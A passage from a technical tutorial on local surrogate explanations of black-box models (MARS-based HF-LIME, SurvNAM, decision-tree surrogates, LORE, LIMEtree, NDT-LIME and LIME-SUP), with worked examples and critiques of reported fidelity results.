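Weaker correlation causes a subtler error. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8 among the neighbours in the running example. The product x₁x₂ then behaves much like a square of either feature, and the best additive surrogate replaces 2x₁x₂ with about 0.98x₁² + 0.98x₂², up to a constant. At s = 0.5 its R² is 0.98, far above the 0.60 when the features are independent. But the curve for x₁ now bends, while f is a straight line in x₁ when x₂ stays at zero. Raising x₁ alone from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.5 to f, whereas the curve rises by 0.74. The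 surrogate therefore predicts well for neighbours in which the two features move together, but is misleading about the effect of changing only one.

Sampling each feature independently avoids this problem, but it produces combinations that never occur in real data. An analyst who takes neighbours from the data should check the correlations between features before interpreting any single curve.

### Hinges instead of smooth curves

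Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that Friedman published in 1991, build the surrogate from hinge functions. A hinge max(0, x − t) is zero up to the knot t and rises in a straight line after it. Its mirror image max(0, t − x) falls to zero at the knot and stays there. Fitting has two passes:

1. The forward pass starts with a constant. At each round it tries every feature and every observed value as a knot, and adds the pair of hinges that reduces the squared error most.
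2. The backward pass removes the terms that contribute least. To choose among the resulting models it uses generalized cross-validation (GCV), which divides the mean squared error by (1 − C/n)². Here n is the number of neighbours and C grows with the number of terms and knots.

GCV does little to keep a local surrogate short, because its penalty on each term weakens as the number of neighbours grows, and the analyst can generate as many neighbours as she likes. With 5,000 neighbours and a penalty of three parameters per term, GCV keeps a term if it lowers the squared error by more than about 0.12%, so a readable explanation needs an explicit cap on the number of terms.

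As an illustration, suppose MARS explains a predicted risk for ages between 40 and 80 as

0.20 + 0.03 · max(0, age − 50) − 0.01 · max(0, 50 − age) − 0.03 · max(0, age − 70).

Below 50, each year adds 0.01 to the risk. Between 50 and 70 it adds 0.03, and after 70 it adds nothing. The second hinge, max(0, 50 − age), has a negative coefficient even though the risk rises with age below 50, because the hinge shrinks as age increases.

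If MARS uses only single hinges, the surrogate is additive. The analyst can also allow products of hinges on different features, up to some maximum degree. These products add interactions, so one plot per feature no longer describes the surrogate completely. In the running example at s = 0.5, one pair of hinges on x₂ with its knot at zero captures 88% of the bend's variance and brings R² to 0.58. Adding products raises R² to 0.98 but requires nine coefficients, compared with six for the exact quadratic.

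MARS creates a product by multiplying a term already in the model by a new hinge, so it can miss an interaction between features that have no effect on their own. For f = x₁x₂ at the origin with independent neighbours, no single hinge reduces the error beyond chance, so the forward pass has no useful hinge to multiply.

### How much MARS gained in tests

*Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, December 2025) combines MARS with the sampling used by LEMON, the linear variant of LIME. The method picks a random direction from x, then draws a distance from a distribution that matches LIME's Gaussian kernel, cut off at the radius that contains 99.9% of the points. It evaluates the black box at those points and fits MARS without further weighting.

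They explained naive Bayes classifiers, random forests of 200 trees and neural networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, at six kernel widths from 0.1 to 4. In the December version, which covers three datasets (Wine, Diabetes and Breast Cancer), they report an RMSE 69.2% lower than LIME's on average. Shrestha and colleagues published another version through an AAAI symposium in May 2026, which renames the method HF-LIME and adds two datasets, on credit and liver disease. The average reduction in that version is 64.8%. The results for the three original datasets are identical in both versions, so the second is an extension rather than a replication.

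LEMON was the other baseline, which makes it possible to separate most of the sampling gain from the gain due to the splines. The step from LIME to LEMON measures better sampling, and the step from LEMON to HF-LIME measures the richer surrogate. Averaging the percentage reductions over all datasets and widths in the published results gives:

| Black box | RMSE reduction, LIME to LEMON (sampling) | RMSE reduction, LEMON to HF-LIME (splines) |
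|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 41% | 26% |
| Random forest | 56% | 47% |
| Neural network | 44% | 23% |
| All | 47% | 32% |

The splines help most with random forests, as one would expect, since a forest's predictions change in steps. The gains also depend on the neighbourhood width. At a width of 4, sampling removes 69% of LIME's error and the splines remove 22% of what remains. At a width of 1, the figures are 21% and 28%. The splines improve most on LEMON at a width of 0.1, where they remove 47% of its error, but the errors there are already small. The average RMSE falls from 0.030 to 0.017 at that width, and from 0.172 to 0.125 at a width of 1.

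The experiment doesn't include MARS fitted to LIME's own samples, so it can't show how much the splines would help without the better sampling. It also doesn't show whether curves or interactions produced the gain. HF-LIME has settings for the maximum interaction degree and the maximum number of terms, but Shrestha and colleagues report neither value, so readers can't tell whether the tested surrogates were additive or how many terms they had.

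HF-LIME has lower error than LEMON in 83 of the 90 comparisons, equal error in five and higher error in two. One of those two is a neural network on the 32-feature Breast Cancer data at LIME's default width, where HF-LIME's RMSE is 0.287 against LEMON's 0.228. MARS could have represented LEMON's linear surrogate, so the higher error probably comes from estimating too rich a model. Shrestha and colleagues also describe HF-LIME's explanations as more stable, but they measured how much RMSE varies between explained inputs, not whether repeated runs on one input give the same explanation.

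HF-LIME's final step could produce a misleading score from a good fit. It treats each hinge's coefficient as that hinge's contribution and aggregates the contributions by feature. If aggregating means adding, age in the example above gets a score of 0.03 − 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.01, although the risk never falls with age. Plotting the fitted curve or reporting its slope at the explained input would avoid this error.

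An earlier method, *BMB-LIME* (Hung and Lee, 2024), averages weighted MARS models fitted to repeated random resamples of the neighbours, and uses a Bayesian model to estimate the uncertainty in each feature's contribution. Hung and Lee report over 89.1% consistency in feature contributions and in Jaccard similarity, a measure of the overlap between two sets of features. For fidelity, they report an adjusted R² "statistically significant by at least 80.5 percent", which could refer to the size of the R² or to the share of cases in which BMB-LIME won. Averaging should make the curves more stable, since a knot that appears in only a few resamples has little influence on the mean. But it produces too many hinges to list, so the reader needs a plot.

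### Additive explanations of survival predictions

Survival models predict how long a patient, or a machine, will last before some event. Their output is a function of time, such as the cumulative hazard H(t), the risk accumulated up to time t. A linear surrogate for such a model usually takes the form of a Cox model, in which the features multiply a baseline hazard H₀(t) by a constant factor. Utkin, Satyukov and Konstantinov (2021), in *SurvNAM*, replace the linear sum inside the Cox model with curves:

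ln H(t | x) ≈ ln H₀(t) + g₁(x₁) + … + g_m(x_m).

A neural additive model supplies the curves, and training minimises the weighted squared error of this approximation over the neighbours and over time. The loss, which Utkin and colleagues describe as convex, is convex in the curves' values but not in the weights of the networks that produce them, so training can still end in a poor solution. Because the curves don't depend on t, the best fit for each neighbour is the time-weighted average of the log hazard ratio, and the surrogate can't show whether an effect fades or grows over time.

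The black box in their experiments was a forest of 500 survival trees. For each local explanation they drew 100 neighbours, which is few for training several neural networks. On data from 686 women with breast cancer, the curve for the number of affected lymph nodes rose steeply above two, as expected, but fell between zero and two, which they attribute to overfitting.

They tried two repairs:

- **A lasso weight on each curve.** This only partly removed the artefacts. In a second dataset the curve for creatinine didn't change until the penalty reached 10,000, because the networks grew their outputs to offset the shrinking weights.
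- **A mixture of a curve and a straight line for each feature, with a penalty on the network weights.** This removed the artefacts and turned the effects of lymph nodes and tumour size into straight lines.

The second repair usefully reduces a curve to a slope when a slope is enough, but when that happens depends partly on the penalty. For creatinine, the weight on the curve fell from 0.922 to 0 as the penalty rose from 0.01 to 1, so the resulting straight line does not prove that the black box is linear in creatinine. In the breast cancer data, the fitted slope parameter is 0.315 for four of the five numerical features, which makes it doubtful that these numbers measure the features' separate effects.

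Utkin and colleagues give no numerical measure of SurvNAM's fidelity to the forest. They compare plotted survival curves for six patients per dataset and report the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. SurvNAM's C-index was slightly higher than the forest's on all five datasets, for example 0.691 against 0.687 on the data with creatinine. But the C-index compares a model's predictions with what happened to patients, so it doesn't measure how closely SurvNAM matches the forest. Utkin and colleagues acknowledge that SurvNAM approximated the forest only weakly on the creatinine data, and suggest correlated features or a poor baseline hazard as the cause.

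The review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) criticises SurvNAM for lacking fidelity guarantees and for the bias that an additive form can introduce. It also asks why an additive model flexible enough to match the black box shouldn't replace the black box. That objection applies to a surrogate for the whole model, but a local surrogate only has to match the black box near one patient and could be useless as a replacement elsewhere.

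A later method, *SurvBeNIM* (Utkin, Eremenko and Konstantinov, 2023), gives up additivity. It replaces the Cox model with an estimator that predicts survival from similar training cases, and learns a function for each feature that affects how similarity is computed. The reader still gets one curve per feature, but can't add the curves to recover the prediction.

### Reducing a curve to a slope and a range

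An additive surrogate gives the reader a plot where a linear one gives a number. Utkin and colleagues themselves count this as a drawback, since a single number is simpler. With ten features there are ten plots to read, and whether people read them correctly is a matter for user tests. When space is short, the analyst can summarise each curve with a local slope and the range over which that slope is a good approximation:

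1. Measure the slope at the explained input as the change in the curve over a short interval around it, such as a quarter of s on each side. This also works for stepped curves, whose exact slope is zero almost everywhere.
2. Choose an error that would not matter to the reader, such as 0.05 in a predicted probability.
3. Extend the straight line in both directions until it differs from the curve by more than that error, or until neighbours become scarce. Report the two end points with the slope.

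For MARS with single hinges, the hinges active at the explained input give the slope directly, and it is exact up to the nearest knot on each side. In the earlier example, a 62-year-old would read that each year between 50 and 70 adds 0.03 to the risk.

In the running example, the curve for x₂ has a slope of zero at the origin. With a tolerance of 0.05, that slope holds for x₂ between −0.22 and 0.22. The curve shows that x₂ has no effect within this range and that the prediction rises beyond it on either side, which is much more informative than the linear surrogate's weight of zero.

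The range covers only changes in the feature itself, with the other features held fixed. The line for x₁ has a slope of 1 throughout the neighbourhood, so its range looks unlimited. But the true effect of x₁ is 1 + 2x₂, which changes by 10% when x₂ moves by 0.05.

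## Fitting a shallow decision tree around the prediction

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether age is above 50, and predicts the same value for all inputs that reach the same leaf. As a local surrogate, it divides the neighbourhood into a few regions, with one predicted value for each. The tree's depth is the number of questions on its longest path. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves and applies at most three questions to any one input, so limiting the depth also limits the number of features in an explanation.

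### Growing the tree on weighted neighbours

The analyst can sample and weight neighbours exactly as LIME does. She then grows a regression tree in three steps.

1. Put all neighbours in one group and give it the value c = Σ π(z)f(z) / Σ π(z), the weighted mean of the black box's outputs.
2. Try every feature and every threshold as a way of dividing the group in two, and keep the split that lowers the weighted squared error most. If the two sides have total weights W₁ and W₂ and means c₁ and c₂, the error falls by W₁W₂ / (W₁ + W₂) · (c₁ − c₂)².
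3. Repeat step 2 inside each new group until the tree reaches its depth limit or the groups become too small.

Each leaf has one parameter, a constant prediction, which is set to the weighted mean because that minimizes the weighted squared error. Some surrogates fit a linear regression in each leaf instead. Splits depend only on the order of a feature's values, so the tree doesn't need scaled features, though the distance inside π still does.

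The procedure is greedy and never revisits an earlier split, so, like MARS, it can miss a pure interaction such as f = x₁x₂ at the origin, where no first split lowers the error by more than chance. A tree that stops when the gain is small will return a single leaf, but one that keeps going will split at an arbitrary threshold and find the interaction at the next level.

### Steps in place of slopes

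In the running example, f = x₁ + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ at the origin, the simplest tree splits both features at 0 and has one leaf for each quadrant. Within a quadrant, x₁ averages ±0.80s, the product 2x₁x₂ averages ±1.27s², and x₂² averages s² whatever the signs. The bend therefore raises all four leaves equally and explains none of the variance. The other two terms give

R² = (0.637 + 1.62s²) / (1 + 6s²).

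A fitted tree would do better by choosing its own thresholds. At s = 0.5 and s = 1, the greedy procedure first splits on x₁ at 0. It then splits on x₂, at +s where x₁ is positive and at −s where x₁ is negative. At s = 0.1, it splits only on x₁.

| Surrogate | R², s = 0.1 | R², s = 0.5 | R², s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Tree, both features split at 0 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
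| Tree with four leaves, greedy splits | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The linear surrogate fits better in the narrow neighbourhood, where f is almost linear, and the trees fit better in the wide one. Shrinking the neighbourhood further can't raise a four-leaf tree's score above 0.88, because four steps approximate a straight slope equally badly at every scale. Adding leaves improves the fit slowly. At s = 0.1, an eight-leaf tree reaches about 0.91, still below the linear surrogate.

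The tree fits better than the linear and quadratic surrogates when the black box jumps at a threshold in one feature. If it jumps from 0 to 1 at some value of x₁, a single split reproduces it exactly, wherever in the neighbourhood the jump lies. The tree can lose this advantage when the jump depends on a combination of features. For a black box that jumps where x₁ + x₂ crosses 0, the greedy four-leaf tree has an R² of 0.60, slightly below the linear surrogate's 0.64.

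Trees are most useful for wide neighbourhoods and for black boxes that split individual features at thresholds, such as random forests and boosted trees. Where the black box changes smoothly, a tree needs many leaves to fit it as well as a linear model with a few weights.

### Reading a rule, a counterfactual and an importance score

With s = 0.5, the greedy tree in the running example has these leaves:

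| Conditions | Predicted value | Share of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0.5 | 1.64 | 8% |
| x₁ > 0 and x₂ ≤ 0.5 | 0.46 | 42% |
| x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ −0.5 | −0.34 | 42% |
| x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ < −0.5 | 0.84 | 8% |

The conditions on the path from the root to the explained input's leaf together form a rule. Here the input is the origin, so the rule is "if x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ −0.5, the prediction is about −0.34". If a path tests the same feature twice, the analyst can merge the two conditions into one interval.

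**Another leaf as a counterfactual.** A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would alter the outcome. The analyst first decides what counts as a different outcome, such as another class or a probability above 0.5. She then finds the leaf with that outcome that x could reach with the smallest change. If the chosen outcome is a positive prediction, this tree's counterfactual is "if x₁ were above 0, the prediction would be 0.46".

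A feature's importance is the total error reduction from its splits, divided by the reduction from all splits in the tree. This gives 46% for x₁ and 54% for x₂. Unlike linear weights, these scores have no sign, so they don't show that increasing x₂ moves the prediction in opposite directions on the two sides of the tree.

The counterfactual in this example is badly wrong. Moving x₁ from 0 to 0.01 changes f by 0.01 but changes the tree's prediction by 0.80. That 0.80 is the difference between the averages of two large regions, and the black box has no jump between them. The rule is also fragile, because on a straight slope the best first split passes through the centre of the neighbourhood, where the explained input sits. A new sample of neighbours could move the threshold slightly to the other side of x and change the tree's prediction for x from −0.34 to 0.46, although the true value is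 0.

The analyst can catch these errors with little computation by querying the black box at the counterfactual point before reporting it, and by stating how far x lies, in units of s, from each threshold on x's path through the tree.

### Changing the surrogate changes the other parts of LIME

In *bLIMEy* ("build LIME yourself"), Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) treat LIME as one combination of three interchangeable modules: the interpretable representation, the sampler, and the model that generates the explanation. Replacing the linear model with a tree affects the choice of the other two modules.

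Fitting a tree sets the split thresholds, so tabular data don't need to be binned first. This avoids the loss of information that limited R² to 0.04 in the binned version of the running example. It also removes a source of randomness, because LIME must draw a raw value from inside each sampled bin before querying the black box.

However, binning also kept LIME's explanation local. Without it, the sampler has to produce nearby points itself, and the black box must give some of them different predictions, because no split can lower the error if every neighbour gets the same output. When Sokol and colleagues compared samplers on the Iris flower data, some had trouble finding the nearest decision boundary.

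They compared the two surrogate families on "two moons", a synthetic dataset of 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, with a random forest as the black box. For one point near a complicated stretch of the boundary, the linear surrogate gave weights of −1.10 and 0.69 and would have put part of the red crescent in the blue class. The tree followed the boundary more closely. Its rules assigned a point to the blue class if the horizontal feature was at most 0.265 or the vertical one was above 0.609, and to the red class if the vertical feature was at most 0.609 and the horizontal one was between 0.295 and 0.528.

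Neither published rule covers a low point whose horizontal value is between 0.265 and 0.295. The comparison illustrates the surrogates but does not measure their fidelity. Sokol and colleagues describe the explained point as carefully selected and report no error for either surrogate. Their black box is a forest, whose boundaries are also axis-aligned steps, so a smooth black box would have been a harder test for the tree.

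### LORE: sampling both sides of the boundary

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), which explains yes/no decisions on tabular data. LORE addresses the sampling problem by building a neighbourhood with examples of both outcomes.

1. A genetic algorithm searches for points close to x that receive the same decision as x. It repeatedly alters and recombines candidate points and keeps the fittest. The settings are ten generations, a crossover probability of 0.5 and a mutation probability of 0.2.
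2. A second search looks for points close to x that receive the opposite decision.
3. LORE merges the two sets and fits a classification tree to the black box's decisions.
4. The path that x follows becomes the decision rule.
5. Paths to leaves with the opposite decision supply the counterfactual rules. LORE keeps those that require the fewest changes to the conditions x satisfies.

Instances can have both categorical and continuous features. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), LORE therefore measures how close two instances are with a weighted sum of the share of categorical features that differ and a normalised distance over the continuous ones.

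Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the tree yields the rule "income at most 30,000 and debt above 5,000, so refuse". A counterfactual rule might be "income above 30,000, so grant". This breaks only one condition of the refusal rule, but an applicant who earns 12,000 would have to more than double their income to meet it. Choosing counterfactuals that break the fewest conditions keeps them short, but they may still be hard to act on.

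LORE's definitions require both kinds of rule to be consistent with the tree, a weaker condition than consistency with the black box. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), from the same group, therefore describes counterfactual rules as changes that "may lead to a different outcome". A bank should run the changed application through its model before promising an applicant a loan based on a counterfactual rule.

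The balanced neighbourhood is much more likely to contain points on both sides of the decision boundary, but because the sampling fixes the mix of decisions, the proportions in a leaf don't estimate how common each decision is near x. If x is far from the boundary, the points with the opposite decision are also far from x, so the tree's thresholds describe the black box's behaviour far from x. LORE also discards the black box's probabilities. Refusals at 51% and 99% get the same label, so the tree cannot show an applicant that a change brought her closer to approval if she would still be refused.

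### LIMEtree: one tree for several classes

LIME explains one class at a time. If a photograph could show a tennis ball, a golden retriever or a Labrador, LIME fits three linear models, which may stress different parts of the picture. The version of Sokol and Flach's *LIMEtree* published in February 2025 fits a single regression tree whose leaves each hold one value per class. All the classes share the same splits, so their explanations can't contradict one another.

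The loss is the weighted squared error summed over the explained classes, halved when there is more than one class to keep it between 0 and 1. LIMEtree fits deeper and deeper trees until the loss falls below a user-set limit. Sokol and Flach warn that a leaf's values may add up to more than 1 and need rescaling. This can't happen when the values are plain averages, because the leaf averages the same neighbours with the same weights for every class, and no neighbour's probabilities add up to more than 1.

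#### What perfect fidelity requires

LIMEtree offers two guarantees of perfect fidelity. Both require a one-to-one match between the tree's binary inputs and the black box's inputs. Images and text meet this condition if the analyst always covers a segment in the same way. Binned tabular data don't, because many different inputs fall into the same combination of bins.

The weaker guarantee covers one point per leaf. For each leaf, the method finds the altered copy that reaches it with the fewest segments covered, queries the black box on that copy, and replaces the leaf's average with the black box's output. Rules and counterfactuals taken from the tree are then exact for those copies, but not necessarily for others in the same leaf.

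Replacing a leaf's average with the black box's prediction for a single copy can change the result substantially. Sokol and Flach divide an image into eight segments, and the black box classifies it as a tennis ball with 99.28% probability. A tree of depth two splits first on whether segment 8, the ball, is visible. In the leaf where the ball is covered and the dog's face is visible, the average puts golden retriever narrowly ahead of Labrador. The replacement would be the prediction for the copy with only the ball covered, which the black box classifies as a golden retriever with 97% probability. The same leaf also contains a copy with three more segments covered, which the black box classifies as a Labrador with 98% probability, so neither the average nor the replacement describes the whole leaf.

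The stronger guarantee covers every copy and needs a complete tree, with one leaf for each combination of segments. For d segments, that means up to 2ᵈ leaves and as many calls to the black box: 256 for eight segments, 2,048 for eleven, and more than a million for twenty. Such a tree has perfect fidelity because it is a lookup table that stores the black box's output for every combination, so the guarantee gives no information about whether the black box is simple near x.

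Sokol and Flach call this "extreme overfitting" but argue that the tree's size matters little when the reader only sees short answers from it. That argument is fair for counterfactuals. For example, they find from the complete tree that covering segments 2, 3 and 7 while leaving the ball visible changes the prediction to golden retriever, at 54%. The argument is weaker for rules, since the rule for the 98% Labrador prediction names all eight segments. They suggest showing such a rule as a partly covered picture.

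The tree's perfect fidelity also holds only for pictures with black patches. In one counterfactual, the black box still predicts a tennis ball when segments 1 and 8 are covered, although segment 8 is the ball. The tree matches this prediction, but the prediction may depend more on the shape of the patches than on the original photograph.

#### How much fidelity the tree gained

Sokol and Flach compared LIMEtree with LIME on three image datasets and two tabular ones, explaining the black box's top three classes for each input. LIME could use every feature. For each class, the table gives the mean squared error of LIME, then that of an ordinary LIMEtree surrogate (without replaced leaf values) at 66% of its maximum depth.

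| Data and black box | Top class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.037 / 0.006 | 0.011 / 0.002 | 0.006 / 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 56 | 0.073 / 0.022 | 0.039 / 0.013 | 0.026 / 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100, RepVGG | 0.033 / 0.006 | 0.010 / 0.002 | 0.006 / 0.001 |
| Wine, logistic regression | 0.029 / 0.008 | 0.014 / 0.003 | 0.020 / 0.007 |
| Forest cover types, neural network | 0.059 / 0.006 | 0.051 / 0.005 | 0.013 / 0.002 |

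The tree has the lower error in all 15 comparisons, by 65% to 90%. For the top class on ImageNet, the typical error falls from about 19 percentage points to about 8. The image results use every possible combination of segments, so they don't depend on random sampling. For tabular data, Sokol and Flach fitted the trees to 10,000 sampled points and describe no separate test points, so the trees may have overfitted.

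They summarise the result as better fidelity at two thirds of LIME's complexity, but the two complexities aren't comparable. LIME's is the share of features with a non-zero weight, while the tree's is its depth divided by the number of features. With 12 segments, LIME has 12 weights and an intercept, while a tree of depth eight can have up to 256 leaves. The experiment shows that a fairly deep tree fits much better than a linear model, but it is weaker evidence that a tree small enough to read would too. Participants in a pilot study found even LIMEtree's displayed tree difficult to use.

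Replacing the leaf averages works on images, where adjusted trees at 75% of full depth still beat LIME. It fails on tabular data, where even at full depth the error for the top class is 0.554 on Wine and 0.456 on forest cover types. Predicting 0.5 for every neighbour would give an error of at most 0.25. When fitting LIMEtree to binned tabular data, it is better to keep the averages or let the tree split the raw features.

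### NDT-LIME: trees with soft splits

A decision tree's hard steps are a poor match for a smooth black box. NDT-LIME, introduced in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026), softens them by fitting an ordinary tree to the weighted neighbours and then rewriting it as a small neural network.

1. The first layer has one unit per split, which outputs +1 if the feature is above the threshold and −1 if it is below.
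2. The second layer has one unit per leaf, which switches on when every split on the leaf's path has the right sign. For a path of l splits, the signed outputs then add up to l, and otherwise to at most l − 2, so a cut-off of l − 1 separates the two cases.
3. The output layer returns the value of the leaf that is on.
4. NDT-LIME replaces the hard ±1 switches with the smooth function tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the threshold. It then adjusts the splits and leaf values by gradient descent to reduce the weighted squared error.

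(The paper prints the cut-off as half of l − 1. With hard switches, that would also turn on some wrong leaves once a path has three or more splits.)

The last step, retraining, is essential. In a plot of two features of the Wine data, softening the tree without retraining gave irregular regions that fitted poorly, and retraining restored a sensible boundary.

#### Fidelity against linear and ordinary-tree surrogates

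The black box in the main experiments was a neural network with four hidden layers. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report these values of R² on the neighbourhood samples:

| Dataset | Linear | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover types | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
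| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The ordinary tree beats the linear surrogate on six datasets, most clearly on California Housing. It loses by more than 0.3 on Diabetes and Ames Housing, the two datasets where a linear model fits well. As in the running example, constant leaves do well where the black box bends or jumps and badly where it slopes.

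The neural tree, which uses soft splits, improves on the ordinary tree on every dataset. The gain on Diabetes is 0.358, probably because the network can approximate a slope. On Ames Housing, the neural tree closes only part of the gap between the ordinary tree and the linear surrogate. A better sampler can matter as much as a better surrogate family. GLIME, which keeps LIME's linear surrogate but samples directly from the neighbourhood, scores 0.825 on Breast Cancer and 0.913 on Ames Housing, higher than the neural tree on both.

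The paper doesn't give the depth of the trees, so readers can't tell how long the explanations were. It also reports that linear surrogates often fall below an R² of 0.2 once the black box has three or more hidden layers. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the black box has four hidden layers and the lowest linear score is 0.243.

#### Stability across repeated runs

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured stability by explaining the same input repeatedly with new random neighbours and averaging the cosine similarity between the resulting lists of feature importances. A similarity of 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The linear surrogate scored at least 0.980 on every dataset and the ordinary tree at least 0.961. The neural tree scored at least 0.990 on four datasets, but 0.973 on California Housing, 0.943 on Iris, 0.931 on forest cover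 types and 0.816 on Digits. A similarity of 0.816 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees between two explanations of the same prediction.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation reflects the neural tree's greater flexibility and may help to uncover a more faithful explanation. Someone would have to run the method many times and compare the results to get that benefit, so the variation is only a drawback for a person who receives a single explanation.

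The ordinary tree's high score for stable feature importance doesn't mean that its rules are stable, because two trees can assign similar importance to each feature and still split at different thresholds. An analyst who intends to show rules should rerun the method and compare the resulting rules.

They also prove that the neural tree's slopes vary continuously with the input, unlike a hard tree's. But the proof holds for one fixed surrogate, whereas LIME trains a new one for every input. In their own comparison, the ordinary tree's explanations for neighbouring inputs were more consistent than the neural tree's on forest cover types, California Housing and Ames Housing.

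#### Whether soft splits still give rules

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos maintain that a reader can trace a path through the neural tree and extract explicit rules, and that the soft boundaries don't obscure them. This is doubtful because every leaf in a soft tree contributes to the prediction, so the path to the strongest leaf is only part of the calculation, whereas the conditions on a hard tree's path are a complete account because one leaf determines the prediction.

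The experiments used γ = 1, which makes the splits very soft. Before training, an input 0.1 above a threshold gives a signal of 0.10, where a hard split would give 1. With features scaled to between 0 and 1, as the paper's definition of the tree assumes, no initial signal can exceed 0.76. Over most of that range tanh is close to a straight line, so the signal rises roughly linearly with the input instead of switching at the threshold. Training can sharpen the splits by increasing their weights. But if it also changes the weights that start at zero, each split depends on several features, and a condition such as "income above 30,000" no longer describes it.

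The analyst can test this on her own data by replacing each soft split in the trained tree with a hard one at the same threshold, recomputing the leaf averages, and measuring R² again. If most of the fidelity remains, the rules are a reasonable summary. If R² falls back to the ordinary tree's level, the improvement came from the soft splits, which the rules leave out. She would then do better to report the neural tree's slopes at x, as she would for a linear surrogate, or to show the ordinary tree with its lower R².

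## Trees with a linear model in each leaf: LIME-SUP and linear model trees

A linear model tree fits a separate linear regression in each leaf, so it only needs to split where the slopes or the level change. By contrast, a tree with constant leaves needs many splits to approximate a slope, and a single linear model can't represent a threshold or an interaction. An explanation from a linear model tree consists of a rule that describes a region and a weighted sum that applies inside it.

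### Growing the tree

1. Fit one linear regression to all the points.
2. Try a range of thresholds for every feature. For each candidate split, fit a regression on either side and add up the two squared errors. Keep the split with the lowest total.
3. Repeat step 2 inside each new group until the tree reaches its maximum depth, the groups become too small, or the regressions fit well enough.
4. Prune the tree by removing splits that barely lower the error on validation points, which played no part in growing it.
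5. Refit the regression in each leaf with the lasso, so that only a few coefficients remain.

With ten features and eight leaves, the whole tree has seven thresholds and 88 coefficients before the lasso removes some. The explanation of one prediction uses only one leaf, so in a tree of depth three it has at most three conditions and 11 coefficients.

### One split in the running example

Take f = x₁ + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ at the origin again, with s = 0.5. The single regression leaves a mean squared error of 0.375. The algorithm then compares the possible splits, and the best threshold for both features is 0.

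| Surrogate | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One regression | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| Split on x₁ at 0 | 0.216 | 0.65 |
| Split on x₂ at 0 | 0.106 | 0.83 |

The algorithm therefore splits on x₂. Either split lets the regressions capture part of the interaction, but only the split on x₂ also helps with the bend, because a parabola falls on one side of its lowest point and rises on the other. The formula for R² at any width is (1 + 4.30s²) / (1 + 6s²). The two leaves are:

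- if x₂ > 0, g = −0.19 + 1.80x₁ + 1.10x₂
- if x₂ ≤ 0, g = −0.19 + 0.20x₁ − 1.10x₂

The true effect of x₁ is 1 + 2x₂ per unit. Since x₂ averages 0.40 in the upper leaf and −0.40 in the lower one, the x₁ coefficients of 1.80 and 0.20 are the average effects in those leaves. The signs of the x₂ coefficients show that the prediction tends to rise as x₂ moves away from zero in either direction.

These two leaves fit much better than the four constant leaves of the greedy tree, which had an R² of 0.55. Another round splits each half again on x₂, near +s and −s, and raises R² to about 0.95. The full quadratic is still the better choice here because it fits this function perfectly. The linear model tree is better when the black box's output jumps at a threshold in one feature.

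A tree with linear leaves can also detect the pure interaction f = x₁x₂ at the origin, which constant-leaf trees and MARS can miss. Splitting on x₂ at 0 gives a positive slope on x₁ in one half and a negative slope in the other, and R² rises from 0 to 0.64. For f = x₁x₂x₃, however, no first split improves the fit, because each half still contains a product that a linear regression can't fit.

### LIME-SUP: one tree for the whole input space

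Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*, proposed using trees with a linear model in each leaf to explain black-box models. They worked in the model-risk group at the bank Wells Fargo, where staff have to check whether a credit model behaves as the business expects.

LIME-SUP fits one tree to the black box's outputs on its training data, rather than sampling neighbours around each input. The tree covers the whole input space. To explain a prediction, the analyst follows the splits to the leaf that contains the input and reads off that leaf's regression. The leaf serves as the neighbourhood, and all the points in it have equal weight.

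Once the tree is built, explaining an input needs no further calls to the black box. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, suggests considering LIME-SUP for real-time applications, where some versions of LIME are difficult to deploy. But every input in a leaf gets the same coefficients, which are fitted to the leaf as a whole and may be poor for an input unlike most others in the leaf.

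#### LIME-SUP-R: splitting on the predictions

The R variant follows the five steps above and uses the black box's fitted responses as the target. For a yes/no outcome, the target can be the predicted probability or its log-odds.

Trying every threshold for every feature is slow, so Hu and colleagues first screen the features with a statistical test that checks whether the regression's errors shift systematically as a feature increases. They then try every threshold for the few highest-scoring features, rather than just the top one, because the test alone did not always pick the feature that lowered the error most.

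#### LIME-SUP-D: splitting on the slopes

To detect changes in slope directly, the D variant computes the partial derivative of the black box's output with respect to each feature at every training point, then grows a tree that groups points with similar derivatives. This tree has constant leaves because a function that is linear within a region has constant derivatives there.

Before each split, the method multiplies each derivative by the standard deviation of its feature in that group. The result is the change in the output for a typical change in the feature, so the effect of an income in dollars can be compared with that of an interest rate in percentage points.

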